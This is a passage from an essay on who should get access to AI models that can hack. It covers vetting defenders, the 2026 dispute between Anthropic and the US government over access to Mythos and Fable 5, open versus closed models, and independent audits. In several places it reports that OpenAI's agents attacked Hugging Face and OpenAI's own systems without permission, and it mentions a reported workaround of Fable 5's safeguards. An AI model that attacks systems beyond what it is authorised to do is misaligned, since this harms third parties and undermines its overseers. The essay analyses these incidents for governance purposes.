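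His 2026 essay does discuss government tyranny. He would protect people by giving everyone a capable AI agent with a private mode that even Meta couldn't look into. But the police would then need more computing power than criminals, while citizens would need more than the state. Citizens might have that if they acted together, but a lone dissident has no more compute than a lone criminal. He also wants Meta to help the police identify people who misuse its systems, which the private mode would make harder because it would hide dissidents and criminals alike. An authoritarian government could also block Meta's service, and a dissident would then be better off running an open-weight model on their own computer.

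### Judging people as well as requests

Since the wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, companies have started to check who is asking. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to write a working attack on a known flaw, and 9,900 of them want to test their own systems while 100 are criminals. Refusing everyone would block the defenders along with the criminals. If the company's checks instead approve 90 per cent of the defenders and 10 per cent of the criminals, 8,910 defenders and 10 criminals get help.

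Whether that is acceptable depends on what ten criminals can do. Helping thousands of defenders may justify also helping ten fraudsters, but it would not justify helping ten people who plan to release a pathogen. The vetting also leaves out 990 honest defenders, who probably have no security department, well-known employer or published work. Salvatore Sanfilippo complains on his blog, antirez, that open-source maintainers outside the access programmes can't find all the flaws they otherwise could, while people with the right interests get the best models.

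Checking people and requests would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's researchers would have passed any background check, and their request to solve a hacking test was legitimate. The agents went wrong by choosing a target whose owner hadn't given permission. A developer could therefore also check for permission, for instance by asking customers to place a code on the system they want to test. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already do this to confirm that a customer controls the site. The check works for live systems, but not for published source code, which anyone may search for flaws.

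Experts can also disagree about whether a model's behaviour is dangerous at all. In June, somebody reported a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the US government restricted the model. Anthropic (2026) argued that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, which its safeguards blocked out of caution, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. It then trained a filter to block the behaviour. If Anthropic's account is right, defenders lost a useful function, while attackers only had to switch to another model.

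### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic and the US government argued about access to the Mythos models for much of the spring and early summer of 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| Around 1 May | News reports say the White House opposes adding about 70 companies |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
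| 12 June | The US government bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |

The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to about 120 (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). It feared misuse, and it thought Anthropic had too little compute to serve them all without slowing down the government's own work. Officials including David Sacks, who advised the administration on AI, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors (The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*). Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios's *Washington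 has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using about a third less computing power than OpenAI in December 2025, which supports Sacks's comparison. But the 70 companies probably wouldn't have needed much. If the first 50 organisations shared Project Glasswing's credits equally, each got up to $2 million. At that rate, 70 more would have used up to $140 million, less than 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Anthropic may have had less spare capacity in the spring. If so, the government was competing for scarce compute with companies that wanted to repair their software, and it may have wanted some of that compute for attacks.

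Under the June order, access to the models depended on nationality. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order shut out foreign employees of American companies and defenders in allied countries. Its terms would have let an American fraudster keep using Fable 5 but barred a British security engineer at an American bank. In practice, Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Some members of Project Glasswing could still use the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine. When the government first relaxed the order, the Commerce Secretary wrote that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune (2026)), all of whom were American.

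European governments had already felt left out. Shopifreaks (2026) reports that when Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in April, only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic. Britain's AISI had tested the model by then. The law firm CMS's commentary *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* adds that it was unclear whether the European Commission's AI Office had access. The Commission won an offer of access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* had reported the wider expansion only ten days before the order.

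*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collected reactions to the shutdown. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to pool its computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. American rules had treated users in these politicians’ countries as defenders one week and as security risks the next, although nothing about those users had changed.

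Each possible decision-maker has its own interests. Companies know their models best, but they also sell them, so they have a reason to favour large customers and overlook rivals. The US government was in a separate dispute with Anthropic throughout. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March. Even if officials had sound security reasons for restricting Mythos 5, an outsider couldn't easily rule out that the dispute had influenced them.

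Sanfilippo would have a government-recognised international organisation of experts judge whether models are safe. Such a body would depend less on any one company or country. But its members would include states that spy on one another, and each would want its own agencies on the list of defenders. Chatham House notes that the Trump administration prefers deals with individual countries, and that the G7 group of rich democracies has discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exclude most countries. A more realistic role for an international body might be to set common rules and hear complaints rather than approve each applicant.

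### Concentration or wide distribution

The best argument for keeping strong models in few hands is that a developer can undo its mistakes. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype that had done most of the hacking. If it had published the weights, it couldn't have recalled them, and anyone with enough chips could have run the same agents. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that secrecy is futile because China would steal closed models. Andrea Miotti of Control AI replied that Zuckerberg's solution was "to just give it to them for free". A closed model may also never be stolen, and if it is, it may reach one state instead of every criminal.

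Zuckerberg's best argument is about who would hold the restricted models. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He expects widely available AI to improve computer security in a similar way, by helping people secure every system. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to keep the powerful models they train to themselves. The attack on Hugging Face gives him some support, because only OpenAI had the model that did most of the damage. Sanfilippo makes the related point that a few chief executives are making hard choices for humanity although nobody selected them to do so.

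The comparison with lawyers is flawed because a court hears both sides before it acts, while a hacker doesn't wait for the victim's AI to respond. Equal access therefore helps most where defenders can prepare, for example by fixing software, and least against a new pathogen.

Distributing models also spreads power less than Zuckerberg suggests. Even if everyone could download the same model, Meta and the few other companies that own most of the world's AI chips could run far more copies of it than anyone else. Zuckerberg relies on this kind of imbalance to restrain criminals, but it also concentrates power in the way he warns against.

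For software, the evidence favours giving defenders a head start and then allowing wide access. Once open models can do the same work, restricting a closed one mainly inconveniences honest people. In biology, restriction is easier to justify, because a few attackers could do enormous harm and defence is slow. Sanfilippo points out that developers can also leave dangerous branches of science out of an open model's training and still have a model that helps a maintainer look for bugs. Moonshot tried something similar with material on cyberattacks, but its model's hacking score fell only modestly, so the method may need to be much more thorough to work.

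### Limits on whoever chooses

Anthropic has said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The June order fell well short of that standard. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* notes that the government hadn't published it. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written reasons, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The rules of the government's early-access scheme are also secret. OpenAI has done better by describing its levels of access and the kinds of organisation it favours.

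If a company publishes its criteria, criminals can learn what to fake, so it might reasonably keep its fraud checks secret. It has much less reason to hide whether it considers an applicant's nationality, size or spending. Some rules work even when everyone knows them. If a company demands proof that an applicant controls the target, an attacker can't easily provide it for somebody else's network.

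A rejected defender also needs someone to appeal to, but nobody appears to have set up an independent body to hear such appeals. Anthropic could negotiate with the Commerce Department and had its models back in 18 days, but a foreign hospital that used them had no comparable route. Courts are slower, and by June two of them had issued contradictory rulings in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. Hugging Face needed help within hours, so an appeal that takes weeks would have been useless to it. A developer could grant temporary access to an organisation that reports an attack, watch how it uses the model, and decide afterwards whether it counts as a defender.

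If restrictions on a model had expiry dates, whoever imposed them would have to justify renewing them. The June executive order caps the government's head start at 30 days, and a company could set a similar limit on its own restrictions. For example, a restriction on hacking ability might lapse after five months unless tests showed that open-weight models were still behind. Approvals for users could also expire, because an approved company may change owners within months.

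Outside auditing has had one serious trial, the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and went through more than a thousand full transcripts of the agents' work, using AI for much of the reading. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any important removals.

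They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. They stand by their conclusions, but the problem will recur as long as investigators need an invitation. In the United States, a federal agency investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission. METR has since listed what a thorough inquiry needs, including the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder).

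No outsider has yet audited how a company or government chooses its defenders. An auditor could check whether the stated criteria explain the decisions on a sample of accepted and rejected applicants. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them, though he controls most of the votes that elect those directors. He wants other companies to give their independent directors the same power.

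Some defensive work doesn't require anyone to decide who counts as a defender. When a company with a restricted model finds a flaw in widely used software and the maintainers fix it, the fix protects both a Finnish hospital and an American bank, and neither has to prove that it qualifies. Criminals who run the same software are protected too, which does little harm. But the company still decides which software to search first, and a hospital with unusual equipment may wait a long time before its software is searched.
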